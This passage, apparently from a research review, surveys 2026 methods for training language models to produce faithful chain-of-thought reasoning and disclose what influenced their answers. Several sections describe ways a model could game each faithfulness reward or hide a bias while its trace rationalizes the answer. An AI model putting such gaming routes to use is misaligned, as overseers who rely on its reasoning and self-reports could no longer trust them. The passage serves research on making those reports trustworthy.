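Other rewards, such as the one to which Yu and colleagues added CIR, test whether the text affected the answer. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) introduce ProFIL, a method that targets "reasoning theater", the text a model writes after it could already give the right answer. They stopped a model's traces after each step, made it answer, and found the first point at which the answer was right. They labeled everything after that point as theater and trained a probe to recognize it from the activations of a frozen copy of the model. During reinforcement learning, they ran each response through the frozen copy and gave no reward if the probe detected too much theater, even if the answer was right.

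On programming problems, the probe flagged 26.7% of responses after ordinary training and 7.6% with ProFIL. The reported reduction of about 100% on school mathematics was small in absolute terms, from three flagged responses in 500 to none.

Parekh and Goyal also tried penalizing length directly. This produced even shorter responses to the programming problems, but the probe flagged 37.4% of them, so ProFIL did more than shorten the text. A judge model with no access to the probe's scores rated 73 of 100 ProFIL responses as faithful, compared with 49 of 100 without ProFIL. The probe still perfectly separated new responses that the researchers had labeled by the stopping test, which suggests that the model had not learned to hide theater from it. The effect on accuracy is less clear. The ProFIL model peaked higher during training (37% compared with 30%) but solved fewer problems at the end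 (18.3% compared with 21.4%), and each kind of training was run only once.

A model can satisfy this filter by stopping as soon as its text makes the answer available. That removes padding but doesn't make the earlier text faithful. The loan model that called an American's small deficit alarming, without mentioning his nationality, would pass if it stopped there. The filter may also discourage useful checking. It counts checking a right answer as theater, even if the same habit would catch a mistake on another problem. Corrections of wrong answers are exempt because they come before the first right one.

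Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, paid a model more directly for depending on its reasoning. Qwen3-8B read group conversations and decided whether to speak, for instance to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. Speaking was right only about 13% of the time. A wrong decision earned 0, and a right one earned

1 + 0.3 × d,

where d is 1 if the complete trace led to a different decision from a trace cut off partway, and 0 otherwise.

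The bonus did not measurably improve faithfulness, perhaps because it also rewarded changes in decisions that were unrelated to the content of the reasons. Cutting traces in half changed 27.7% of the untrained model's decisions, but in a control experiment, replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without any reasoning, this model speaks almost every time, so any disturbance to the trace pushes it towards speaking, which the reward counted as dependence on the reasons. A model could therefore earn the bonus by needing some text before its decision, regardless of its content. It could also open each trace with an argument for the wrong decision and then reverse it.

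The 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two rates is a better estimate of how much the content of the reasoning mattered. The table shows this difference before training and after three runs with each reward.

| Training | Effect of the content (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Reward for right decisions | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Reward with the bonus | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

The runs with the bonus averaged 8.4 points, and the runs without it averaged 2.9. But two runs with the same reward differed by as much as 18 points, so three runs of each are too few to show that the bonus helped. None of the six runs matched the untrained model.

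This negative result has limits too. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the responses earned the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal. Mendi and Bent reduced that to about 3 in 16 in a longer run, but reported only that the decisions didn't improve. The untrained model may also have had little rationalization to remove, since a probe could barely predict its decision before it began to reason but predicted it almost perfectly at the end of the trace. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this bonus, but weaker evidence against rewarding dependence in general.

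### Reports of what changed the answer

A trace can influence the answer and still omit what biased it, so some researchers reward models for disclosing the bias. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, start with questions such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. They insert a word, as in "Jordan secretly stayed late", and check whether the model's answer changes, perhaps from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model then explains its answer. The explanation earns 1 if it mentions a word that changed the answer or leaves out a word that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

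Half of the training examples contain a word that changed the answer, so always or never mentioning the word earns an average reward of only 0.5. The researchers evaluate models by the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the model mentions it. If a model mentions 40 of 50 words that changed the answer and 10 of 50 that didn't, the correlation is 0.6.

Training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. When the inserted text was a hint about the answer, such as a teacher's opinion, the reported correlations were 0.66 and 0.61. The paper gives the same two figures for models trained only to say whether a hint had changed their answer, so one pair may be a mistake. These models could often detect an influence but still left it out of their explanations, which suggests that models need to learn disclosure separately.

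A model could also earn the reward by using general knowledge. It might learn that words like "secretly" usually change judgments of motive and mention them for that reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have done with coffee stains and good looks. Cheah and colleagues did not test whether an outside model could guess the influences equally well. Learning also transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. Llama trained on single words reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no such transfer. The program that detects mentions looks for forms of the inserted word, so it could miss a paraphrase, and it would apparently give credit for "the word 'secretly' did not affect my decision".

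Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, judge disclosure by whether it helps a second model predict what the first would answer without a planted cue. The second model reads the question with the cue, along with the first model's trace and answer. Traces that allow a correct prediction become good examples for training. The first model rewrites the rest, explicitly stating any influence the cue had, until the prediction succeeds or ten attempts have failed. This training encourages the model to disclose the cue's influence but, unlike the repaired reward of Ferreira and colleagues, doesn't discourage it from using the cue.

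Hase and Potts used models with up to 235 billion parameters, far larger than those in most of this work. Their training improved the detection of planted cues by about 35 points, on a scale that counts both missed influences and false alarms. For more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question, predictions improved by only 2 points. The gain on cues that recommend an option also did not carry over to cues that argue against one. A model could satisfy this reward by learning when to add the sentence "the professor's opinion swayed me", which may be accurate even if the rest of the trace remains a rationalization.

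*Position* (2026) suggests using the explanation to decide how to change the question. If a fact is cited in a trace as decisive, researchers change that fact and check whether the answer changes as the trace implies. This works without planted cues, and a model can't learn to handle one particular cue in advance. Used alone, it would miss influences that don't appear in the trace.

### Explanations that keep up with behavior

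Before training began, Cheah and colleagues worked out which insertions mattered. The model then changed during training, so the reward may have taught it to describe its earlier behavior. But Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that outdated explanations can still teach a model to describe its current behavior.

The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions containing a hint and asked how its answer would change if the hint were removed. They then trained it to imitate the replies that were correct for the original model. A second term in the training objective limited but did not eliminate drift in its ordinary answers. On new questions where the original explanation no longer matched the model's behavior, the trained model's explanation matched its current behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgments about Reddit posts and 63%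 for decisions to refuse a request. Without the second term, the explanations fit the original behavior better.

Guo and colleagues also compared the drifted model's explanations with an outsider's, as Nisbett and Wilson recommended. They trained another copy of the original model to explain the drifted model's answers. It was right 78.5% of the time, while the drifted model was right about itself 88% of the time. They also copied activations from one question to another. Interventions that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term. Some of the same internal computation therefore seems to produce both the answer and the explanation, as one would want from a faithful report.

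The conditions for this effect are unclear. When Guo and colleagues corrupted some of the training explanations, the effect appeared if at least 70% still matched the model's current behavior, but not at 60%. Yet training Qwen on a Llama model's explanations also produced the effect, and those matched Qwen's original explanations on only 53% of examples. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell to 69% in that case, but it still described its own behavior better than Llama's. Changing the learning rate also gave results that don't fit the researchers' account.

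Predicting what it would answer without a hint is a narrower task for a model than explaining its answer, because the questioner names the hint. The model could predict accurately and still never mention an influence that nobody asked about. The training also needs hints that change the answer only some of the time. If hints almost never change it, a model can score well by always replying that nothing would change.

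### Design choices

These experiments suggest giving the scorer information about the model's behavior as well as the text. PEX and evidence checks can reject bad explanations, but they can't detect when a well-supported explanation played no part in the answer. To find out whether headlines influenced the forecast about Korda, researchers could remove them from the prompt and run the model several times. If the average forecast rises from 4% to 8%, a trace that cites only the base rate has left out an important influence. Like Chai and colleagues' judge, the scorer doesn't need to know the outcome, in this case whether Korda won.

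Rewarding an answer's dependence on a trace makes sense only if the trace comes before the answer. A separate report may come afterwards, as in the experiment by Cheah and colleagues, but a scorer should then judge it only as a report. The model should finish either one before it learns the outcome or which parts of the prompt the researchers will change. Later editing can't substitute for this, because even the writer of a skeleton-guided trace starts from the answer.

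A faithfulness measure also needs controls:

- **Filler and borrowed text.** Replacing a trace with neutral text of the same length, or with a trace about another question, separates dependence on the reasons from dependence on having some text there.
- **An outsider.** The model should name the influences on its answer more accurately than a second model that sees only the question and answer.
- **Unfamiliar influences.** The test should include kinds of cue that were absent from training, including cues that argue against an option, and cases where the cue made no difference.
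- **A measure that training didn't reward.** Sun found that training on one faithfulness measure doesn't consistently improve the others. For instance, training a model to do better on a test that inserts mistakes into its trace did not reliably improve its results when the trace was cut short.
- **Repeated training runs.** A large number of test questions can't make up for having trained only one model with each reward.
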